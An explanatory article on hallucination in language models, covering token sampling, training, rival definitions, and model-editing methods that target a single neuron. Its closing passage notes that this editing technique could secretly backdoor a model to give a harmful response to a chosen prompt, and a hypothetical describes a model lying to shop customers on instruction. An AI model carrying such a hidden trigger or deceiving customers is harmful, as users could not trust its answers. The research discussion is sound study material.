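# Hallucination in language models and why a particular prompt produces an undesired output

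## What does a language model do when it answers a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and by repeating this it can write answers, essays and code. The text it receives is called the prompt. Sometimes the response presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as true. Researchers call such an output a hallucination.

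Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, for the paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, whose initials are not PGGB. DeepSeek, in a mode that writes out reasoning before the answer, gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three searched the web, and all three were wrong. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the answers included "I don't know" or a question about where the user had come across the letters.

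### From the prompt to feature vectors

A chat service puts a system prompt before the user's question, usually without showing it to the user. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions about matters such as role and tone. Claude's runs to thousands of tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer string is split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which splits into D/EEP/SEE/K. An obscure acronym like PGGB would probably be split too. Each token has an index number in the model's vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin follow the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through these steps, and with a two-sentence system prompt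 in front, the input becomes 29 index numbers.

The model then replaces each index number with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Tokens with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the vector for "sweet" is close to the one for "honey" and far from the one for "soup". The vectors pass through a series of layers, which are stages of computation that each take in a vector for every token and output an adjusted vector for every token. A feature vector is the list of numbers by which a layer represents the text read so far. The one at the last token matters most here, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

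Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current models, consists mainly of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream of vectors into another's (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025), so the vector at the question mark can come to reflect "PGGB" and "stand for" together. Some heads have roles that are fairly easy to interpret, such as linking the object of a sentence to its verb. Feed-forward layers process one token's vector at a time. Both add their results to the existing vector.

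The output of each of these parts depends on the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. The weights stay fixed while the model answers. A prompt changes only the vectors that pass through the network, and those are gone when the conversation ends. So anything a model has retained about PGGB is somewhere in the weights, which contain no list of acronyms to look up.

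### Choosing the next token

At the top of the stack, the model turns the last feature vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the scores go in unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the tokens that already have the highest scores, and higher ones even the probabilities out.

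Suppose a user asks only what PGGB means. To keep the example small, assume that only five tokens could begin the response. The scores below are invented, and the formula converts them into probabilities.

| Next token | Response it would open | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect Guard Group Buy | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Polynomial | Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
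| Production | Production Guild of Great Britain | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Privately | Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| I | I don't know | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, about 30 runs in 100 would open with "Perfect" and about 20 with "Production", even with the same weights and prompt. Real models vary in this way too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model had one. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

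Developers could have the software always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. With this method, called greedy decoding, an identical prompt would always give an identical response. Jurafsky and Martin explain that people rarely do this with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Unrestricted sampling draws from a vocabulary with many odd tokens, each very improbable, that together come up often enough to produce strange sentences. Developers usually compromise by lowering the temperature.

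Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce false answers, because it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens without changing the ranking that the weights produce. In the invented table, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the combined probability of the three false openings from 0.69 to 0.76, because two of them have the highest scores. If "Production" had scored highest, the same change would have made a false opening less likely.

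Once the software has drawn a token, it adds that token to the end of the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next one. If the draw was "Perfect", the model then continues a text in which PGGB stands for "Perfect" something, and "Guard", "Group" and "Buy" can follow. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Perfect" had a probability of 0.30 and the three later tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the full phrase would have a probability of 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.08. Any one invented expansion can therefore be rare even when invented expansions are common as a group, which is one way that three models, or three attempts, can give different wrong answers.

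The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The same loop produces written-out reasoning, such as the text DeepSeek wrote before its PGGB answer, and later tokens depend on that text. Reasoning can help a great deal with problems that break into steps, but here it did not supply the missing name.

The last row of the table is an abstention, a response that declines to answer for lack of knowledge. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. These categories are for people grading the output. The model generates "I don't know" by sampling tokens, as it does any other response, so the phrase appears only if its first token is drawn.

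### How training sets the weights

A new network predicts badly at first. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, but also books and Wikipedia. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. If the next word in the text is "all", the penalty is about 0.82. If it is a word with a probability of only 0.08, the penalty is about 2.53. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

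To predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", or of a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*, a model has to learn some arithmetic and some literary history. But the training penalty depends only on what the text says next, not on whether it is true. OpenAI points out that pretraining text carries no true or false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. Spelling follows consistent rules, so spelling mistakes largely disappear as models grow, but a pet's birthday follows no rule that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes models toward some false outputs even when every sentence in the training text is true.

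A pretrained model is also a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of exercises look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

Post-training is the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, usually in several steps. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. They also train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better, to make the preferred kind of response more probable. Finally, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, typically in mathematics.

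The last step of training concerns truth directly, for questions with a checkable answer. The preference step does so only as far as the judges favour true responses. One published set of preference pairs includes a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred response states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". According to the textbook, such data still seem to help, provided the preferred response is better than the rejected one. In another pair from the same set, the rejected response to "What is malaria?" is "I don't know what malaria is", which is sensible to discourage when the answer is so widely available. These judgments shape the weights before a user types a question, and no judge grades the model's answer before it appears.

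### Probability and truth

The probabilities a language model computes are a good guide to how far to trust it only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its outputs are right. Similarly, it should rain on about 70% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Pretrained models can be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the possible responses are the letters A to D. The model's probabilities closely matched the share of right answers before reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that adjusts the weights according to rewards, but matched it less well afterwards. Jurafsky and Martin write more generally that language models are not well calibrated, which is probably truer of the assistants people use than of the pretrained models they are built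 on.

Good calibration would not have corrected the answer to the PGGB question. A calibrated model that gives its best answer a probability of 0.30 is wrong on about 70% of such questions. A model can even be perfectly calibrated when its probabilities don't help identify the correct answer, as when it gives every letter 0.25 on four-choice questions whose correct letters are spread evenly. Outside multiple choice, probabilities are harder to interpret because the same claim can begin with many different tokens. The probability of "Perfect" is the probability that this token comes next, not the probability that PGGB means Perfect Guard Group Buy.

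The model answers the question about *The Origin of Species* through the same steps. "Charles" gets a high probability, then "Darwin" does, and the answer is true because the training text repeatedly connects Darwin with the book and the weights reflect that. The software never compares "Charles Darwin" with a library catalogue, just as it never compares "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with a register of organisations. Such a check is easy to build for a narrow purpose. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it cannot do most of what people want from a language model. A chat service can give its model a search engine, which often helps, but the search results are added to the prompt as text, and the model still predicts tokens from there.

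This makes the PGGB answers hard to classify. If the draw in the invented example had landed on "Production", the same weights would have produced a true answer with no firmer basis than the false ones. It is unclear, then, whether an output is a hallucination because it is false, because it lacks support, or because the model presents it with confidence. We also need to explain why this prompt produced a hallucination when the question about Darwin's book does not. That explanation matters in practice for model editing, in which researchers change a small part of a trained model to alter particular responses, because they have to decide which part to change.

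## Which wrong outputs count as hallucinations?

Researchers define hallucination in several ways, so even an ordinary output can count as a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Much of the disagreement comes from the word's history. Language researchers first used it for tasks in which the model worked from a given text, so a reader could compare the output with that text. When a user asks what PGGB stands for, the user supplies no text to compare the answer with.

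### From bad translations to false answers

Computer vision researchers Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade had already used the word in 1999 for their "face hallucination" program, which added plausible detail to low-resolution pictures of faces. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that this was a kind of hallucination to exploit rather than avoid.

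In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this use to work published in 2019, in which changes to an input sentence led a system to produce a translation unrelated to it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" that is translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". A bilingual reader can spot the error by comparing the two sentences, without knowing whether Michael really went.

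Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied a similar test to summaries. By their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the document fails to support any stretch of it. Paraphrases and inferences from the document are allowed. One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A model's summary gave the year as 2016. This was true, but it counts as a hallucination because the article didn't mention it. (The same summary also renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin.)

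They then had trained annotators compare 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four from models and one from a journalist. Three annotators read every pair, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word of it. By this measure, between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries were hallucinated, as were 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' sentences had originally introduced the articles and often contained true information that the rest of the article did not repeat, but over 90% of the material the models brought in from outside the article was wrong. Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may add facts from background knowledge if they are true and improve it, though they noted that researchers had not agreed on this.

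Ji and colleagues' survey defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition is incomplete for prompts that provide no source. Some question-answering research treated world knowledge as the source, and hallucination gradually came to include any fluent false statement. Meta was already describing hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true" when it released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021. The older meaning remains in use. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes both meanings, describing hallucinations as fluent outputs that are "factually incorrect, unsupported, or context-unfaithful".

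### The rival definitions

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", and their 2026 paper adds that the model states them confidently. By their account, a misspelt greeting is an error but not a hallucination. For their proofs, they divide the set of plausible responses $\mathcal{X}$ into errors $\mathcal{E}$ and valid responses $\mathcal{V}$, which include abstentions, and study the probability that a model's output falls in $\mathcal{E}$. They don't rule on borderline cases, so anyone who applies the result has to decide which responses, other than abstentions, belong in each set.

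Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, define hallucinations as "non-factual or non-sensical information generated by the model". This drops the requirement that the output be plausible, so gibberish counts. In practice, their work on model editing uses a looser standard, under which a model hallucinates when it responds to a particular prompt in an undesirable way. Editing researchers usually check this by comparing the response with the one they wanted.

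*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an output that is "inconsistent with either its training corpus or the input context". It treats agreement with the outside world as a separate property, called factuality. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted the 2024 games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a user instead supplies a document stating that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the games.

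Bang and colleagues separate the two because they need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which requires no new facts, while a search engine can supply facts that the training data lack. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Augenstein and colleagues had argued for the same separation in 2024 because judging factuality requires an outside authority. But checking outputs against the training data instead is hard, since few people outside a company can search its models' training data. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking models about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse.

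The definitions of Kalai and of Bang are more similar if all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues assume this in their proofs and point out that a factual error then can't be grounded in the training data. But real training data contain many errors, and a model that repeats one produces a falsehood that is grounded in the data.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition compares the output with some reference that settles what is true, and that researchers often leave the reference unstated. They imagine a prompt containing the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. A researcher working on general questions might not, because it is true. In their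 proposed definition, an output $y$ hallucinates if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output $y$. $W$ is the reference, which might be a document, a database or the real world, and $P$ is the rule for deciding which source prevails when sources conflict. The function $T$ labels each claim true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

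This definition makes the choice of reference explicit, but it does not fully cover the older definitions. If an article never gives the year of an election, a summary that adds "2016" would pass because the article leaves the year unknown, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count the addition as a hallucination. An evaluator can reach the same verdict as Maynez and colleagues by treating the article as complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their own summarisation example, but then anything the article omits counts as false, even if it is true.

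### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues divided them by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one model described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the year 2016.

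Ji and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their intrinsic example is a summary that says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021, when the source gives 2019. The two tests can give opposite results. Maynez and colleagues' rule would probably make the Ebola error extrinsic, because the year 2021 comes from outside the source. Khan's supposed term as mayor would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' rule, because the source neither confirms nor contradicts it.

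Later papers disagree about how to classify contradictions of the training data. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for inconsistency with the input and "extrinsic" for inconsistency with the training data. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for outputs that contradict the training data or external reality. But *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, classes unfaithfulness to the training data as intrinsic. A wrong birthday that contradicts the training data therefore changes category from one paper to another. The year 2016 in the summary also changes category, because Bang and colleagues count statements that the input doesn't support as intrinsic, while Maynez and colleagues count them as extrinsic. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its figure for "extrinsic hallucinations".

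### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Ji and colleagues defend applying the word to language models because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. With text, though, the reader is the one who has trouble telling them apart. A model answering the PGGB question has no perception that could have gone wrong, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". The computer scientist Mary Shaw has also objected that the word makes software seem human and presents plain errors as quirks. A survey of fourteen bibliographic databases by Maleki and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found no consistent usage of the word.

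"Confabulation" is a common alternative term. In medicine, it refers to false memories that a patient invents without meaning to deceive anyone. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) defines it more narrowly as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai fit this definition well. If the model had given 3 July every time, the answer would have been just as wrong, but not a confabulation in this sense.

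The narrower meaning is useful because software can check for disagreement among sampled answers without knowing the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues do this with semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary in meaning. However, the narrower meaning excludes errors that the model repeats consistently across samples. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which could include a guess that happens to be right. Like "hallucination", "confabulation" is borrowed from human psychology, but it refers to memory rather than perception.

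In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to "hallucination". For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", so even the models' true statements are true only by accident. They consider "hallucination" misleading because it suggests a system that usually perceives the world correctly and occasionally misperceives it. In fact, the same process generates both true and false outputs.

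"By accident" seems too strong for an answer like "Charles Darwin", which has so much support in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. The word "bullshit" is also open to objection, since not caring about the truth is an attitude and software may not have attitudes. Hicks and colleagues partly allow for this with a weaker category, "soft bullshit", which requires no intention to mislead. The larger, practical problem is that a label applied to true and false outputs alike doesn't distinguish the ones that need correcting.

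### How hallucination differs from lying

On the usual account, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to deceive. To call "Perfect Guard Group Buy" a lie, we would need evidence beyond the output itself that DeepSeek had the right expansion available and that something led it to give another one.

Suppose, by contrast, that a shop's system prompt includes a stock list showing no umbrellas and an instruction to tell customers that everything is in stock. A model that follows the instruction will give a false answer about umbrellas even though the correct information is in its prompt, so giving it better information wouldn't help. People disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive, but this is much closer to lying than the PGGB answer is.

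Bluffing falls between the two. Liu and colleagues describe "incentive errors", in which a model may have information about its own uncertainty but sounds confident because of its training or prompting. They want to exclude these errors and reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. But their formula tests only whether the output contains a false claim, so it can also count bluffs and lies. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Distinguishing a bluff from a mistake requires evidence from inside the model or from its responses to other prompts.

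### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six outputs. It leaves out Liu and colleagues' proposal, whose verdicts depend on the reference an evaluator chooses.

- **Miscount:** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3.
- **Lucky guess:** a model with no firm basis for its answer happens to give the correct expansion of PGGB.
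- **Copied misconception:** a model repeats from its training data that people use only 10% of their brains.
- **Outdated fact:** a model names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host after the Paris games.
- **Requested fiction:** a user asks for a short story and gets one.
- **True addition:** a summary correctly dates the London election to 2016, though the article doesn't.

| Output | Unfaithful to the source | Plausible falsehood | Non-factual or nonsensical | Inconsistent with input or training data | Confabulation (wrong and arbitrary) | Bullshit |
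|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the count varies | Yes |
| Lucky guess | No source to check | No | No | If the training data don't support it | No | Yes |
| Copied misconception | No source to check | Yes | Yes | No | No, if stable | Yes |
| Outdated fact | No source to check | Yes | Yes | No | No, if stable | Yes |
| Requested fiction | No source to check | No | Yes, read literally | Unclear | No | Unclear |
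| True addition | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the miscount draws nearly unanimous agreement. The prompt itself contains the evidence against the answer, even though the model receives the word as tokens rather than letters.

Fiction is the most awkward case. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exempt it when they say that post-training should stop models from producing confident falsehoods. Sutton and colleagues' wording doesn't exempt it, although they presumably don't want to edit a model for writing a novel. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the invented events may have no support in the training data, but the user asked the model to invent them.

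Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, distinguish imagination from hallucination by what the prompt permits. If a user supplies a list of facts for a story, new events that respect the list are imagination, and details that conflict with it are hallucinations. They scored 79 models on the same 80 tasks, which also included writing code and solving practical problems. On all 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to compare, models with higher imagination scores tended to have lower hallucination scores. The scoring may explain part of this pattern, because an answer earned full credit for imagination only if it passed a check for support. They also tested 189 possible links between particular types of imagination and hallucination. After controls for shared scoring components and the models' general capability, 23 links remained statistically significant,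 and 22 of those were negative. This is some evidence against treating invention and hallucination as the same thing.

### Choosing a definition

For someone summarising medical records, faithfulness to the source is the safest standard, because even a true addition could be mistaken for something in the patient's file. Someone asking a general question mostly needs to know whether the answer is true, so "plausible falsehood" fits better. Bang and colleagues' definition is more useful to a developer choosing a remedy, because the Tokyo answer needs newer information, while the invented description of the Storyhouse bookshop needs a model that abstains. Farquhar and colleagues' "confabulation" suits automatic detection when there is no answer key, as long as nobody assumes that a stable answer is correct.

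To explain why a prompt fails, we need a broader definition, in which a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported but presented as true. This definition includes copied misconceptions and outdated facts, which have different causes from random guesses, and excludes fiction that a user requested. It also includes the lucky guess about PGGB, because the model answered without adequate support and could easily have given a false answer on the next attempt. An engineer editing the model might see nothing to fix there, since the response is already the one they want.

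## What is a hallucinating prompt, and how does an edit target it?

Model editing usually starts with one bad response. Sutton and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model at great expense, and perhaps had a regulator certify it, before discovering that certain prompts produce undesirable responses. Retraining would cost a lot, might not fix those responses and could introduce new errors. The company would prefer to change the response to each known prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

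A hallucinating prompt is one for which a given model's output differs from the desired output. The engineer supplies the prompt, $p$, and a target output, $r$, the response the model should give after the edit. For the PGGB question, the target could be "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know". The definition doesn't depend on truth, so the engineer determines what counts as a failure by choosing the target.

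### Multi-CounterFact and ZsRE

To test their method, Sutton and colleagues needed thousands of prompts with known answers. They took them from two datasets, Multi-CounterFact and ZsRE.

Multi-CounterFact is a filtered version of CounterFact, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each built on a true fact from the public database Wikidata. Each record has a short statement for the model to complete, a true answer and a false one. For example, *counterfact tracing*, a public dataset of these prompts, pairs "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with the true answer "French" and the false answer "English". Models give the false answers a low probability before editing, so getting a model to produce one is a demanding test of an editing method. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues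 (2022) removed records that would assign different answers to the same statement, so that they could insert thousands of edits into one model without contradictions.

ZsRE consists of factual questions, and its target outputs are real answers.

According to an appendix to their paper, Sutton and colleagues correct hallucinations by comparing the model's response with the true answer in Multi-CounterFact, or with the target output in ZsRE, and editing the model to give that answer. Multi-CounterFact also includes false answers, but these corrections don't target them.

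They collected the prompts for which each model missed the expected output and counted them all as hallucinations "regardless of the factuality of the model's original response". Many prompts meet this definition. By a similar measure, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the expected answer to only 26.4% of 10,000 ZsRE facts before editing.

### True responses that fail and false ones that pass

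A program can sort thousands of prompts by comparing the text of each response with the text of the listed answer, but this labels some true responses as hallucinations. For example, *counterfact tracing* includes the prompt "Toko Yasuda, the" and lists "guitar" as the true answer because Yasuda plays the guitar, but hardly anyone would continue the sentence that way. The table shows how the comparison labels other responses, all invented for illustration.

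| Prompt | Expected output | Response | Matches the expected output? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toko Yasuda, the | guitar | musician | No | Yes |
| Louane, a native | French | of France | No | Yes |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | French | the language of Molière | No | Yes |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | French | French, which she first learned at forty | Yes | No |

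Real responses can also be hard to judge against the expected output. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, GPT-J continued "The language of X-Faktor was" with "created by the team of the same name", where the expected output was "Hungarian". In another, Llama 3 continued "Louane, a native" with "of Normandy, France". Either response may be false, but the mismatch doesn't prove it, because the dataset expected a language in both cases, while GPT-J wrote about who created X-Faktor and Llama 3 named a place. Their third example is a clearer error by the dataset's standard. Mamba, a smaller model, completed "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" with "Armenian", where the expected output was "French".

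The comparison also misses falsehoods. After the edit, Mamba's response about Devedjian began "French. He was born in Paris, France," which counts as a success whether or not the birthplace is right. A model also passes if it repeats a reference answer that is wrong or outdated. Unless the engineer has chosen an abstention as the target, "I don't know" fails just as an invented answer does.

None of this weakens Sutton and colleagues' main results much, because they want to know whether an edit can replace one chosen response with another. But we shouldn't read the number of prompts they collected as a count of false statements.

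### The failure rate of a prompt

When the software samples tokens, one response is not enough to classify a prompt. The failure rate of a prompt is the probability that a model's response to that prompt, sampled under fixed settings, is undesired. If $M$ is the model, $s$ stands for the settings and $U$ is the set of undesired responses, the failure rate is

$$F(p) = \sum_{y \in U} P_{M,s}(y \mid p)$$

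In the invented PGGB example, suppose each opening token always leads to the response in its row. If only "Production Guild of Great Britain" is acceptable, the prompt has a failure rate of 0.80 at a temperature of 1. If the engineer also accepts "I don't know", the rate drops to 0.69 with no change to the model. Lowering the temperature raises both failure rates. With greedy decoding, the response always begins with "Perfect", so the failure rate is 1. Whether a prompt counts as a hallucinating prompt therefore depends on the model, its settings and the reference answer.

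Researchers sometimes test an edit on a model that didn't make the errors being corrected. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) built an editing test from 238 short biographies that GPT-3 had written and annotators had checked sentence by sentence. They used the matching Wikipedia sentences as 1,392 corrections, which is a better standard of truth than a one-word answer. But they edited GPT2-XL, an older model that hadn't made these errors, and first had to train it on the biographies to make the task suitable. The test measures how well an edit can make GPT2-XL produce the Wikipedia sentences, but not which prompts would have made it hallucinate in the first place.

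*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses prompts by something close to their failure rate. The prompts ask for Python packages, which are collections of reusable code that programmers install by name. For instance, when asked for packages to use with a weather centre's tools, Llama 3.1 listed real ones such as "cffi" alongside "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr", which don't exist. An attacker could register malicious code under an invented name and wait for people to install it.

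They gave each prompt to a model five times and kept it if more than half of the responses named at least one invented package. A package counted as real only if the official Python index listed a release from before the model's training data ended. They repeated the selection for each model, which left 741 prompts for DeepSeekCoder, 609 for Qwen3 and 1,134 for Llama 3.1. For their evaluations, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least probable tokens.

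Five samples give only a rough estimate of a prompt's failure rate. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.3 has about a 16% chance of producing three or more bad responses out of five, which would put it on the list. Such a prompt will probably do better when sampled again, even if nobody edits the model. A fair test of an edit therefore needs new samples from both the unedited and edited models.

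Liu, Zhao and colleagues reduced the average share of responses with an invented package from 85.0% to 20.5% on the prompts they used for editing. The share with at least one real package rose from 80.1% to 85.3%. They needed both figures because a model can avoid inventing packages by not naming any. ROME, an older editing method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, cut Llama 3.1's share of responses with an invented package from 83.2% to 15.9%, but only 1.1% of the edited model's responses named a real one. If we count useless responses as undesired, ROME increased the failure rate.

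The source of the prompts also matters. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' question-answering errors and succeeded 38.5% of the time, far less often than earlier work had reported.

### How a single neuron can correct a response

Sutton and colleagues' basic edit changes one neuron in one layer. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has a list of input weights and a list of output weights. The layer multiplies the incoming feature vector by the input weights to get a single number, which an activation function turns into roughly zero if it is well below zero. The layer then multiplies the output weights by the result and adds the product to the feature vector, so a neuron with a result of zero adds nothing. Some models include a further multiplication in this process.

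The edit has five steps:

1. Run the hallucinating prompt through the model, and record the feature vector that enters the chosen layer at the last token.
2. Find the neuron whose input weights have the smallest total size, ignoring their signs. The model probably relies on it little.
3. Replace those input weights with a detector for the recorded vector.
4. Use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model produce the target.
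5. Replace the neuron's output weights with that vector.

The detector compares directions. Models scale their feature vectors before they reach the neuron, so, after a simple conversion, we can treat each one as a point on a sphere of radius 1. Let $\tau$ be the recorded vector for the hallucinating prompt and $\varphi$ the vector for whatever prompt a user enters. In its simplest form, the detector computes

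$$f = \alpha\left(\langle \varphi, \tau \rangle - 1 + \theta\right)$$

Here $\langle \varphi, \tau \rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The threshold $\theta$ sets how far apart they can be, and $\alpha$ scales up the result. Sutton and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.005 and $\alpha$ to 10,000. The hallucinating prompt then gives $f = 50$, a strong response. A prompt whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with $\tau$ gives −950, which the activation function maps to nearly zero. Only vectors within about 5.7 degrees of $\tau$ set off the detector.

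The formula needs a constant term, but Llama and Mamba have no place to store one. Sutton and colleagues therefore find a direction along which nearly all feature vectors have the same length, and use that length as the constant.

For the output vector $u$, the program minimises

$$\Lambda(u) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log s_i(u) + \gamma \frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u_0\|^2}$$

The target has $T$ tokens, and $s_i(u)$ is the model's confidence in token $i$, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The first term is much like the pretraining penalty, applied to one short text. In the second term, $u_0$ is the neuron's old list of output weights and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the program penalises a large $u$. Gradient descent adjusts $u$ in small steps that reduce the total, while the other weights stay fixed.

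The procedure works the same way whether the old response was a guess, a copied misconception or a true answer in unwanted words. The edit doesn't erase whatever produced "Armenian", so if a user rewords the question enough to move the feature vector out of the detector's range, the neuron doesn't activate and the old response can return. A different system prompt might have the same effect, because the vector at the last token reflects all the text before it. Sutton and colleagues made the edit this narrow to protect the rest of the model, whereas other researchers try to change a fact under all wordings. The procedure also works whether or not the target response is true, so someone who distributes a model could secretly make it give a harmful response to a chosen prompt.

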